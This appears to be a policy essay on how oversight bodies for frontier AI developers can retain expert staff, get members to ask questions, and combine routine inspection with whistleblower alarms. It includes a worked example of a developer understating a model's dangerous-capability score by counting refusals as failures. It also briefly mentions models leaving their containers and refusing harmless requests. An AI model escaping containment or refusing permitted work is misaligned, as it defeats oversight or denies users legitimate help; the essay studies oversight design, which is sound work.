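The formula assumes that nobody arrives with relevant knowledge, everyone learns at the same speed, knowledge never goes out of date and everyone leaves after the same length of service. If each member is instead equally likely to leave in any year, however long they have served, the share past the learning stage is e^(−L/T), where T is the average length of service.

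| Average service (L = 4 years) | Everyone leaves at the same point | People leave at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0% | 37% |
| 8 years | 50% | 61% |
| 12 years | 67% | 72% |

For the same average length of service, a committee whose members leave at random has more experience than one with a term limit, because a few of its members stay for a very long time. An oversight body can therefore survive quite high turnover as long as it doesn't force out its longest-serving staff.

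The other way to raise the share is to reduce L by hiring people who already know the subject. For example, an engineer who has trained large models might need only a year to learn the body's procedures and the developers' systems. Two-year postings would then give the body the same 50 per cent as the eight-year limit in Congress, and six-year postings would give it 83 per cent. However, knowledge of AI goes out of date, so the budget needs to include time for reviewers to keep up with research. If this takes one day a week, the two-year postings would provide experienced review for only 40 per cent of the time the body pays for.

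A body can also reduce the risk of capture without dismissing anyone. It could limit the terms of the board members who make the final decisions, keep its technical staff for as long as they want to stay, and assign each reviewer to a different developer every few years. A reviewer reassigned from OpenAI to Google has to learn a new company's systems but still knows how to test a model. The body would lose much less experience this way than with a term limit on the whole staff, though rotation does little about a reviewer who sympathises with the industry as a whole.

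### Hiring people who used to work for the overseen

The intelligence committees save learning time by hiring former intelligence officers. Arthur Rizer of the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, says in the institute's article that such people know "where the bodies are buried" and which issues to examine. Mieke Eoyang of Third Way, a centrist think tank, adds that they have contacts inside the agencies who can give them information. Former officers usually have a security clearance already, which saves more time.

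The obvious worry about hiring former insiders is their loyalties. Eoyang says former officers may favour particular programmes and contractors, and some return to work for an agency after leaving the committee. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that anyone hoping to return has a reason to avoid offending a future employer. It also says former insiders may have a narrow, compliant outlook, and that it is hard to think of a committee staff member with a career background in civil liberties, government accountability or privacy. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of whether former insiders find more or fewer problems than other staff.

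Rules on moving between reviewer and developer jobs can deal with reviewers who might favour a company they hope to work for. They can't help with an honest reviewer who regards a practice as normal because everyone at their old company did it. An oversight body also needs staff from other backgrounds, such as aviation safety, financial auditing or academic security research, to question those practices.

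Some AI evaluators already have professional or personal ties to frontier developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives nevertheless consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies.

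AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. This is largely right, although it is also a convenient argument for the companies. Someone who has helped to release a frontier model under deadline knows which tests a hurried team is likely to cut short. An oversight body that refused to hire such people would be more independent but less effective. A sensible compromise is to have former insiders help decide what to examine, exclude them from work involving their former employer, and let colleagues without such ties judge how serious the findings are.

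### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a technical staff that did not depend on the agencies for its expertise. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to explain the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office, and congressional committees asked it for studies. By the end it had about 140 staff, who drew on outside experts and panels of people with competing interests in a subject. Their reports usually described several policies and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress.

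The office produced about 750 reports. Its 1983 review of lie detectors found little research to support their use in screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. Its studies of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield raised serious doubts about whether the system, including its software, would work in a real attack. The plan's supporters resented these studies, but they gave members of Congress a technical opinion from people who were not trying to build the shield.

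Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and decided to start with Congress itself. Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment said that it duplicated the work of other agencies and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to influence legislation. Some conservatives also thought it was biased against them. Its defenders, who included some Republicans, replied that its budget of a little over $20 million a year was small compared with the programmes it examined. Congress withdrew the money and the office closed in September 1995, though the law that created it has never been repealed.

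The reports survived, but the staff dispersed, and committees lost a permanent team that knew both the technology and how Congress works. Other congressional agencies took over parts of the job, and in 2019 the GAO created a larger science and technology team to do similar assessments. It is hard to say how much better Congress would have legislated with the office still open, since members were always free to ignore it. The office also advised Congress without any power to inspect, so it could not have replaced an oversight body.

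The complaint about slow reports was probably the fairest, and it would be more serious for AI because developers replace their models so quickly. A technical office for AI would need to answer some questions within days and keep its long studies for subjects that change slowly, such as how companies decide whether a model is safe to release. The equal split between parties gave both sides a say in the office's work, but it didn't save the office, because a simple majority could still end the funding.

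### Pay and staffing at today's AI bodies

Technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure pay packages, and a few earn hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The UK AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, though EU staff pay little tax.

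Salaries understate the pay gap because reviewers may also have to give up shares. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion.

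Even so, Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited well. In August 2025 it said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and it now says it has over 100 technical staff. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some call a "tour of duty" in government. They also seem to be good at the work. The New York Times reports that the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

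The AI Security Institute attracts technical staff partly by paying more than the civil service normally does. Its founders also freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, promises early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish, which should help staff keep their knowledge current as well as attract them. However, accounts from people who joined don't show how many good candidates refused because of the pay. Staff on a tour of duty also leave when it ends, so the institute will have to keep replacing them.

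The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers but finds hiring harder. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When enforcement began in August, the safety unit and the unit that handles regulation and compliance had 71 people combined, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that these two units needed at least 200. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring them to about 110 if nobody left.

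Those posts depend on the budget, and some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. Candidates must be EU citizens, register in a recruitment database and pass a general test. Transformer reports that hiring takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs, and that pressure to balance nationalities slows it further. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

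The office has attracted some strong recruits, including one from Google and one from the British institute. But at least two of its staff moved to the British institute in 2025, so governments are also competing with one another for staff. More money would help the office less if candidates still had to wait months for an answer. The one-year contracts are another weakness, because people good enough to review a frontier developer can probably find more secure jobs.

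CAISSI's first problem is its budget. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per person, its $10 million a year would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the budget for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million by including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the staff, computing and programmes for the centre's assigned tasks would cost $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for a well-equipped one. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million.

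The centre's leadership is also unstable. ABC News reports that it hired a director in April 2026 who was gone within days, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Losing them would hurt an organisation this small. Someone considering a large pay cut to work there would also want to know who would be in charge and whether the job would still exist in a year, and the centre can't offer much reassurance on either.

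### Ways to close the gap

Special pay scales have the best record so far. The British institute pays a civil-service salary plus a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. This lets the government pay scarce specialists more without raising everyone else's salary. However, colleagues on ordinary pay can resent the arrangement, and a later government might cut the allowance. The institute also calculates its pension contribution on the base salary alone, so the package is less generous than it looks. No public body will match a developer's pay, but it can pay enough for a committed person to take the job and still afford a mortgage.

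Secondment means borrowing people from another employer for a fixed period. It is quick, brings in current knowledge and lets researchers try government work without giving up their careers. But secondees all leave after a short stay, which is the worst case in the rotation table, and they take what they have learned with them. Secondees from a developer also have a conflict of interest because they know they will return to it. A body should borrow from universities, security agencies and other regulators first, and use secondees to support a permanent core staff.

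Several oversight bodies could also share a technical team. The Office of Technology Assessment served every committee in Congress, and the EU now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support the Commission's supervision. Pooling makes sense when specialists are scarce. California, New York and Illinois, which have similar laws on frontier AI, could share a team that none of them could easily assemble alone. However, the bodies may all need the same biosecurity expert at the same time, and they will all miss any problem that the shared team misses. A part-time panel is also better suited to advising on difficult judgements than to reading logs every day. Each body therefore needs at least a few technical staff of its own, who can at minimum work out what to ask the shared team.

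AI tools could do some of an oversight body's review work. A model can search millions of log entries, compare a company's release records with its safety policy and rerun routine tests, so these tasks would depend less on retaining staff. The tools would help most where the body has too much material and its staff already know what a problem looks like, and much less where nobody on the staff could recognise a wrong answer. The best tools may also come from the companies under review, so the body would be relying on one developer's model to check that developer or its rivals. It should run the tools on computers it controls, use models from more than one source, and regularly hide known problems in the files to measure how many the tools find. It would still need experienced reviewers to design those trials and interpret the misses.

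## Getting overseers to ask about what they do not understand

Even a well-staffed oversight body learns little if its people keep quiet when something puzzles them. Asking a question reveals what the asker does not know, so someone whose standing depends on seeming competent may prefer to say nothing. For example, a board member who asks what "fine-tuning" means after six months in the job shows the developer and every colleague in the room that they didn't know. When someone stays quiet instead, the others tend to take the silence for satisfaction and move on.

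### Questions and answers in intelligence briefings

Zegart argues that briefings are "only as good as the questions asked in them". *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay by a former deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, describes relaxed understandings between senior senators and CIA directors from 1947 into the 1970s. Congress asked the CIA few questions, and the directors volunteered little except their budget requirements.

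Once Congress did start asking questions, the wording mattered. In a news report carried on the R Street Institute's website, Mieke Eoyang, a former committee staffer, said that questioning agency leaders was like "a game of 20 questions", because they answered only if the question was precise. A typical reply was "We don't do that under that authority." An agency could truthfully say this while doing the same thing under a different authority, and a legislator who didn't know that agencies have several would not notice what had been left out. This is the narrow-answer problem, in which a reply is true of the question's exact words but omits what the questioner wanted to know.

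Legislators would ask better questions if they had read the material. A staffer estimated to Zegart that fewer than half of members went to the secure location where they can read classified documents. That is one person's guess, but complaints from 2013 fit it. After Edward Snowden leaked details of government data collection, Representative Brad Sherman said that members could see the intelligence but had no staff or counsel to help them decipher it, according to Nextgov's *Congress Turns to Intel Committees as Members Seek Details on Data Collection*. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid had no sympathy for colleagues who skipped briefings and then complained of ignorance. Reading a technical file with nobody to explain it is a poor use of a busy legislator's time, but a member who hasn't read it will struggle to ask a precise question.

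These accounts don't reveal how often embarrassment keeps an overseer quiet. Economists have measured something close to it in a very different setting.

### What it costs to ask

Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, distinguish two reasons for not asking. Signalling is the worry that a question will lower the other person's opinion of you. Shame is the discomfort of asking someone who already has a low opinion of you. In their model, a person asks only if

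V + [φ(p₁) − φ(p₀)] + ψ(p₁) > 0

V is the value of the advice minus the trouble of getting it. The adviser puts the probability that the person is able at p₁ if they ask and p₀ if they don't. The function φ measures how much the person values being thought able. The bracket is therefore the signalling effect of asking, which is negative when asking makes the person look less able and zero when the adviser already knows their ability. The function ψ measures how comfortable the conversation is, and is negative when the adviser thinks poorly of the person, whether or not the question caused this.

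The experiment involved 1,247 pairs of people in 70 villages in Karnataka, India. Each pair had a seeker and an adviser. The seeker could win a prize worth, on average, more than a day's wage by guessing which of two boxes held it. Seekers began with a few clues, each 55 per cent likely to be right, and could usually get more by giving these up and visiting their adviser within three days. Everyone had already taken a short reasoning test. In some villages the number of starting clues was random, while in others it rose with the seeker's score, so advisers could take a visit as a sign of a low score. In some villages the researchers also told the adviser the seeker's score, whether or not the seeker came.

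The table gives the estimated share of low scorers with few clues who chose to ask.

| | Adviser not told the score | Adviser told the score |
|---|---|---|
| Clues were random | 20.9% | 7.3% |
| Clues depended on the score | 9.4% | 18.2% |

Asking fell by 55 per cent when it hinted at a low score (p = 0.04). The hint was fairly weak, since a visit lowered the probability that a seeker was a high scorer only from 53 to 41 per cent. When clues were random, telling the adviser the seeker's score reduced asking by 65 per cent, though this estimate is less certain (p = 0.08). Asking could not signal ability in those villages, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues attribute the fall to shame.

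The 18.2 per cent figure is the most interesting one for anyone designing a procedure. These advisers knew the score and knew that it determined the clues, so the seeker's need for help was obvious, and the rate of asking recovered almost completely. The experiment was not designed to explain why, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues offer only hypotheses. One plausible reason is that seekers could no longer appear not to need help by staying silent.

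Signalling seemed to matter most between people who were not close, and shame between friends or members of the same caste. If the same is true of overseers, a reviewer meeting a developer's scientists for the first time will worry about looking ignorant, while an evaluator who has shared the scientists' office for a year may be ashamed to ask about something everyone assumes the evaluator learned in the first week.

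The percentages won't transfer to an oversight body. The villagers asked one person for help with a small game, whereas overseers often ask in front of a group. Asking is also part of an overseer's job, so a question should reveal less about them. But the villagers could win a prize, while most of the benefit of an overseer's question goes to the public. Still, the random assignment gives good reason to think that people will forgo useful information to protect their reputation, even when asking would damage it only slightly.

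### Directors who each think they are alone

In a meeting, overseers also take cues from one another. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for its management. The sample covered more than 200 medium-sized US public companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When a company was doing badly, its directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their doubts about its strategy, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. This made them less likely to voice those doubts, and the board less likely to change course.

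The magazine gives an example from a small public health group in Denver. One board member wanted the group to run an illegal needle exchange. Mary Seawell, the vice president, and the seven others were uncomfortable with breaking the law, but they sat through months of meetings on how to run the exchange because each thought the rest supported the plan. When Seawell finally objected, several others quickly joined in.

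Westphal and Bednar found more of this misjudgement on boards whose directors had different backgrounds and few friendships with one another. This is a problem for an AI oversight body, which needs engineers, auditors and security specialists who may never have met. Letting them get to know each other might help, but not reliably. Benoît Monin, a social psychologist who also studies the bias, notes that researchers usually blame directors' silence on too much cohesion, and nobody yet knows when friendship encourages dissent and when it suppresses it.

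Company boards resemble oversight bodies fairly closely, since in both, outsiders judge full-time managers who control most of the information. But the study was a survey, so some other feature of boards with few friendships could explain why their directors stayed silent. The directors were also hiding doubts about a strategy they presumably understood. Admitting that you can't follow a test result is more embarrassing than admitting that you disagree with a plan, so overseers might be even quieter, though the study can't establish that.

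### Three reasons for the same silence

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored low on a test of dangerous knowledge, and nobody on the oversight body asks anything. One member may know that they don't understand how the developer chose the pass mark, but have had no chance to ask. This member needs time in the meeting to get an explanation.

Another member may assume that a low score means the model lacks the knowledge, without realising that the model might have refused to answer. Encouraging this person to speak up will not help, because they do not know there is anything to ask. Someone else has to raise the point, or the body needs a procedure that covers it automatically.

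A third member may have spotted the problem with refusals but stay quiet for fear that the answer is obvious and asking would look foolish. Longer briefings could make this worse. Chandrasekhar and colleagues point out that once everyone knows that everyone has the information, asking for clarification suggests that you couldn't understand it. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues tested ways of spreading information in Indian villages during the 2016 demonetisation, when the government withdrew large banknotes, and found that telling everyone is not always the best strategy. Members who hide their confusion need a less embarrassing way to ask.

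A body can find out which problem it has by asking members to write a short unsigned note before a meeting, saying what they think the developer tested and what they don't understand. Confident mistakes in the notes indicate that members don't realise they have misunderstood. If the notes list plenty of gaps that nobody mentions in the meeting, members are hiding them. If members do raise the gaps but still can't follow the answers, the body needs more expertise.

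### Ways to make asking easier

The obvious answer to Sherman's complaint is to have technical staff in the room. Former staff explain in the Federalist Society's *The Role of Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2018) that each member of the Senate Intelligence Committee has a dedicated staffer, called a designee, while members of the House committee have no equivalent. A good staffer can quietly explain a term and notice a narrow answer when it is given. However, members may leave all the thinking to staff, and an engineer might lose more face than a legislator by asking a basic question.

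An oversight body could assign somebody to ask the basic questions at each meeting. One company director, quoted in O'Reilly's *Behind Closed Doors*, felt able to ask only "two or three tough questions" before becoming a nuisance. An assigned questioner needn't worry about that. Chandrasekhar and colleagues' model suggests choosing the most respected engineer rather than a newcomer, because someone whose ability nobody doubts loses little by asking. However, colleagues may come to treat the questions as a ritual, and the questioner can still ask only about gaps they notice.

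Standard written questions help cover gaps that reviewers don't notice during a review. Before every review, the body sends each developer the same list, asking for example which versions the developer tested, how it scored refusals and which planned tests it didn't run. Because the list is always the same, nobody can use it to infer what a particular reviewer doesn't know. But developers will learn to prepare polished answers, and a list written last year won't cover this year's techniques. After each review, the body should add a question that would have uncovered whatever most recently surprised it. It also needs some way to compel a reply. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic a quite precise question about models leaving their containers, and his office still complained that the company had not addressed it.

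A duty to volunteer material facts puts the burden on the party that knows them, but it must be specific to work. US law already requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and this did not prevent the evasions that Eoyang describes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are more precise. Plant operators must give it information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and must report within two working days anything they identify as having significant implications for public safety. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, but that provision applies only if the Commission asks.

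An AI oversight body could define a fact as material if knowing it might lead a reasonable reviewer to change a conclusion or run another test. The developer would still decide first which facts qualify, and could bury an important one in thousands of pages. Requiring a short list, ranked by importance and signed by a named executive, would make that harder. Even then, a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. OpenAI, for example, could not have disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach during the days before it recognised that role.

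Private preparatory sessions let members ask naive questions without an audience. In *Challenge in the boardroom*, Pernelet and Brennan (2023) recorded nine meetings of three boards running local bodies in England's National Health Service, which met partly in public and partly in private, and classified 418 questions and 510 answers. They found that directors could be reluctant to challenge managers in public, even constructively, and that the franker exchanges happened in private. Their companion paper on the same boards, *Impression management at board meetings*, argues that directors and managers worked together in public to give an impression of challenge and satisfactory answers. The sample is small, and the boards kept confidential issues for the private sessions, so the subject matter may explain some of the difference.

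Questions raised in a private session may never reach the developer. *Courage and speaking up in board meetings*, from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, warns that saving big questions for smaller groups can fragment decisions and increase groupthink. An oversight body should therefore hold the session without the developer, shortly before the formal meeting, and end it with a list of questions that someone must ask on the record. Westphal also suggests that people write down their concerns anonymously for the leader to read out. This addresses pluralistic ignorance directly, though members of a five-person body may guess who wrote what.

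An oversight body can require every report to list what the reviewers could not determine, why it matters and who holds the missing evidence. This gives reviewers a professional reason to admit ignorance, because leaving the list empty amounts to claiming that they settled every important question. The likely failure is that reviewers fill the list with boilerplate about evaluation being a young science. A developer may also quote the list to discredit the findings, and reviewers can't list gaps they haven't recognised.

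### A narrow answer about a test result

Suppose a developer has promised to strengthen its security if a model can answer at least 40 per cent of 200 hard questions about biological weapons. The chair of the oversight body asks whether the new model scored below the threshold. The developer's head of safety truthfully replies that it scored 18 per cent. A chair with no technical background might well thank them and go on to the next item.

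The developer had tested the version with its safeguards switched on. That version refused 150 of the 200 questions, and the developer counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The version got 36 of the other 50 right, which is 18 per cent of all 200 questions but 72 per cent of those it answered.

An engineer on the body's staff then asks which version the developer tested, how many questions the model refused and how the developer scored the refusals. The answers reveal the gap but don't prove that the model is over the threshold, because it might have been unable to answer the questions it refused. The developer's promise was about what the model is able to do, and the 18 per cent only measured how the product behaves, so the engineer also asks what the model scored with its safeguards removed. If it got 140 questions right, it scored 70 per cent, and the developer must strengthen its security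 to keep its promise.

The head of safety might reply that there is no score for that version "under the framework". This answer is also narrow, because a research team could have run the same test for its own purposes. The engineer should ask whether anyone at the company has tried these questions, or similar ones, on any version without safeguards. If nobody has, the reviewers should report that they could not determine whether the model exceeds the threshold, and that the developer could find out by running the 200 questions again.

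The chair could have uncovered most of the problem without knowing anything about refusals, by asking what happened with the other 82 per cent of the questions. Asking whether the company knew of anything that made its answer misleading would also have helped, because the head of safety would then have had to lie to conceal the refusals.

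## Combining routine inspection with outside alarms

In that example, the chair had a test result to ask about, but an oversight body often doesn't know that anything has happened. It can look for problems itself, on a schedule or by sampling, which political scientists call a "police patrol". Or it can wait for a whistleblower, journalist or victim to report one, which they call a "fire alarm". Most bodies need both, and the hard part is deciding where to rely on each.

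### The case for waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz introduced the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). At the time, many scholars accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it seldom examined agencies unprompted. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress mostly relied on fire alarms and had good reasons to.

A fire-alarm system takes work to set up, because Congress has to give people the means to monitor an agency themselves. *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) lists these means as access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court and help with organising. After that, other people do most of the monitoring. For example, a farmer will notice a missing subsidy payment without being prompted by a senator.

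Complaints also help legislators decide what matters. Laws often have such vague goals that it is hard to say what counts as a violation until somebody objects. A patrol can sample only a small part of an agency's work, and much of what it examines will be fine. Legislators seeking re-election get credit for solving a constituent's problem but little for inspecting something that worried nobody. On this view, Congress won't neglect oversight, because oversight by complaint takes little effort and wins votes. Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that it may also prevent trouble, since an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave.

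This is a strong argument, and it explains how a legislature that holds few hearings might still control an agency. But it works only if somebody outside the agency sees the violation, recognises it as one and reports it honestly.

### When to believe an informant

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, by Lupia and McCubbins (1994), addresses the risk that informants lie. In their model, an agency proposes a new policy, and a legislator must accept it or keep the existing one without knowing which would suit her better. An informant who knows tells her that the proposal is "better" or "worse", but may be lying. With probability v, a third party then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied incurs a penalty t. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate the proposal herself before deciding.

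Four conditions can help her learn from the informant:

- The informant expects to pay a penalty for lying.
- Someone who knows the facts takes a costly action that she can observe.
- The informant probably wants the same outcome as she does.
- Someone may verify the message.

Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient for an overseer to learn from an informant. If none of the conditions holds, she learns nothing. Strengthening a condition never reduces what she can learn.

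The expected penalty is t × v, so a large fine achieves little if nobody can check the claim. The prospect of a penalty deters only false accusations that would gain the accuser less than this amount. If a rival company would gain $50 million from a false accusation and expects to lose $5 million for making it, the penalty gives an oversight body no reason to believe that company, though it might deter someone with less to gain.

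In the model, the condition about costly action refers to the agency's cost of making a proposal, though people often summarise it as a cost to speaking. If that cost is high, the legislator can infer that the new policy would change something substantial. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, applies the idea to informants, who may be credible because they take costly actions. An engineer who gives up a job and shares to report a danger is more persuasive than an anonymous post. However, requiring a large sacrifice also silences people whose worries are real but modest. An oversight body should want people to be able to speak without much sacrifice, and should gain confidence by checking what they say.

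An overseer will struggle to find outside groups that share its interests. Bawn argues that groups which win or lose from regulation usually have more extreme preferences than the legislature does, though the legislature generally knows which side each group is on. An AI overseer can likewise expect a developer's rival or a campaign group to exaggerate, and allow for it. Opposing groups can also deter each other from lying, because each would gladly expose the other's lies. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on issues that matter to many informed groups.

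Bias also affects which problems people report. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on officials who hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit, but not when the official wrongly grants one. Similarly, AI customers will complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but a customer whom it helped with something dangerous has good reason to keep quiet. Cameron and Gordon also cite research on American courts which found that a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention.

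### What legislatures do in practice

Later studies found more patrolling than McCubbins and Schwartz expected. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, reports data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach suggesting that patrols had come to outnumber responses to alarms, at least in domestic policy. Aberbach attributes this to the public's loss of faith in government during the 1970s and 1980s, which made it rewarding for legislators to look for failures. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, also finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

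Other researchers see a decline. MacDonald (2023) documents a long fall in one committee's oversight of the bureaucracy. A study by Elaine Kamarck, summarised in LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, concludes that Congress still answers alarms but has become less willing to patrol. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different periods and committees. The measure also matters, because counting letters and phone calls gives a far higher total than counting only hearings.

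The timing of patrols reveals more than their number. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) examines oversight hearings from 1946 to 2010. Earlier research had found that hearings increase when different parties control Congress and the presidency. MacDonald and McGrath found just as many when one party had newly gained control of both. In data from 1999 to 2011, committees in these periods concentrated on agencies that were ideologically close to them. MacDonald and McGrath suggest that the committees were using friendly officials to undo the previous president's policies, though they cannot show this definitively.

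Hearings of this kind may be useful. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. But their schedule depends on political opportunity, so a dangerous agency may go unexamined. A body that inspects AI developers should therefore set its schedule by risk rather than political interest.

Alarms also depend on an individual deciding to act on a complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that scholars know much less about legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that produce complaints.

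### Why alarms fail in secret fields

Few outsiders watch intelligence agencies closely, so alarms about them are rare. Johnson counts only four between 1975 and 2003 that set off major investigations. Those four led to roughly three years of intense inquiry, compared with 28 years in which the committees relied on routine policing, which they carried out with varying enthusiasm.

Before 1975, officials had little to fear from routine inspection or outside alarms, and some of the members of Congress who nominally oversaw the CIA preferred not to be told about its work. When the CIA's director tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of operations abroad in 1973, Stennis told him to go ahead with them but added, "I don't want to know!"

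In late 1974, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied inside the United States. The Senate set up the Church Committee, and government investigators found much more than the newspaper had reported. They uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, intelligence files on more than a million Americans, illegal opening of mail, and FBI smear campaigns against activists that ran from 1956 to 1971. An alarm about one abuse had led to a search that exposed many others, some of which had begun nearly twenty years earlier.

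Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, but these could also miss things. In the 1980s, staff at the White House's National Security Council secretly arranged support for rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had restricted such support. When the committees' leaders asked the staff about rumours of this, the staff denied them face to face. Lee Hamilton, whom Johnson considers a dedicated overseer, believed the denials. A Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the affair in 1986. Johnson concludes that overseers should question suspects under oath and then check the rumours anyway.

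In 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' communications whether or not anyone suspected them of a crime. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had existed for 37 years, had already been briefed on the collection of phone records, so the leak mainly informed the public and the rest of Congress. In this case, the overseers' main problem was that they couldn't tell anyone what they knew.

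### How attention surges and fades

Johnson draws on these episodes for what he calls a shock theory. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick, 2018), a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, summarises the theory. A scandal or disaster leads to a short, well-publicised investigation. The overseers then patrol intensively to prevent a repeat, and may pass new laws. Eventually their attention moves elsewhere, their monitoring lapses, and the next scandal restarts the cycle.

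Members of Congress have reasons to let monitoring lapse. They need time to raise campaign money, and *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Johnson, 2018) adds that knowing about a secret operation beforehand can be dangerous to them, because a member who knew shares the blame if it goes wrong, while one who didn't can claim innocence. AI overseers could face the same temptation, since a reviewer who has examined a model and found nothing will look worse after a disaster than one who never examined it.

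The theory describes American intelligence oversight well, but it is hard to test because there have been few major shocks and it is easy to decide afterwards that one was too small to count. Johnson thinks sustained media coverage triggers intensive investigations, yet Snowden's leaks stayed on front pages for months and led to only a modest response from Congress. Johnson worked for the Church Committee, which may make him a demanding judge of its successors. Slick, a former CIA officer, also recognises the pattern, although he considers American intelligence oversight more intrusive than any other country's.

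A body founded after an AI scandal will probably have the most money and attention in its first two years, when it knows least about the companies. If it spends everything investigating that scandal, it may have no inspections running when attention fades.

### How much comfort to take from silence

When nobody complains, either nothing is wrong or nobody who knows is speaking. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the difference matters. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year (p = 0.2). If there is a failure, somebody raises an alarm with probability a. If there isn't, somebody raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time (f = 0.05). Then:

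P(failure given silence) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If alarms catch 80 per cent of failures, the probability of a failure when no alarm has been raised is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5 per cent, a quarter of the original 20 per cent. If alarms catch only 20 per cent of failures, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.76), or about 17 per cent, so the body learns almost nothing from the silence.

Now suppose the body inspects a silent developer, using a method that would catch 60 per cent of failures (d = 0.6) and never reports a failure that isn't there. After a clean result, the hidden failures shrink by a further factor of 1 − d:

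P(failure given silence and a clean inspection) = p(1 − a)(1 − d) / [p(1 − a)(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| | Alarms catch 80% of failures | Alarms catch 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden failure after silence | 5% | 17% |
| Chance after silence and a clean inspection | 2% | 8% |
| Chance that inspecting a silent developer finds a failure | 3% | 10% |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 80% | 50% |

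An inspection is therefore more than three times as likely to find something where alarms are weak. In the bottom row, with the same rate of false alarms, a report from a secretive company has only a 50 per cent chance of pointing to a serious failure, because genuine reports are so rare. The body should still investigate it, since that chance was only 20 per cent before the report.

The inspection formula assumes independence, meaning that an inspection is as likely to catch a failure nobody reported as one that somebody did. That is optimistic, because a manager who frightens staff into silence may also keep awkward records away from inspectors. If the inspection would catch only 20 per cent of the unreported failures, a clean result leaves a risk of about 14 per cent, not 8. Inspectors can reduce this problem by using evidence that the potential informants don't control. For example, where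 alarms depend on what staff are willing to say, inspectors should examine computing logs that managers can't edit.

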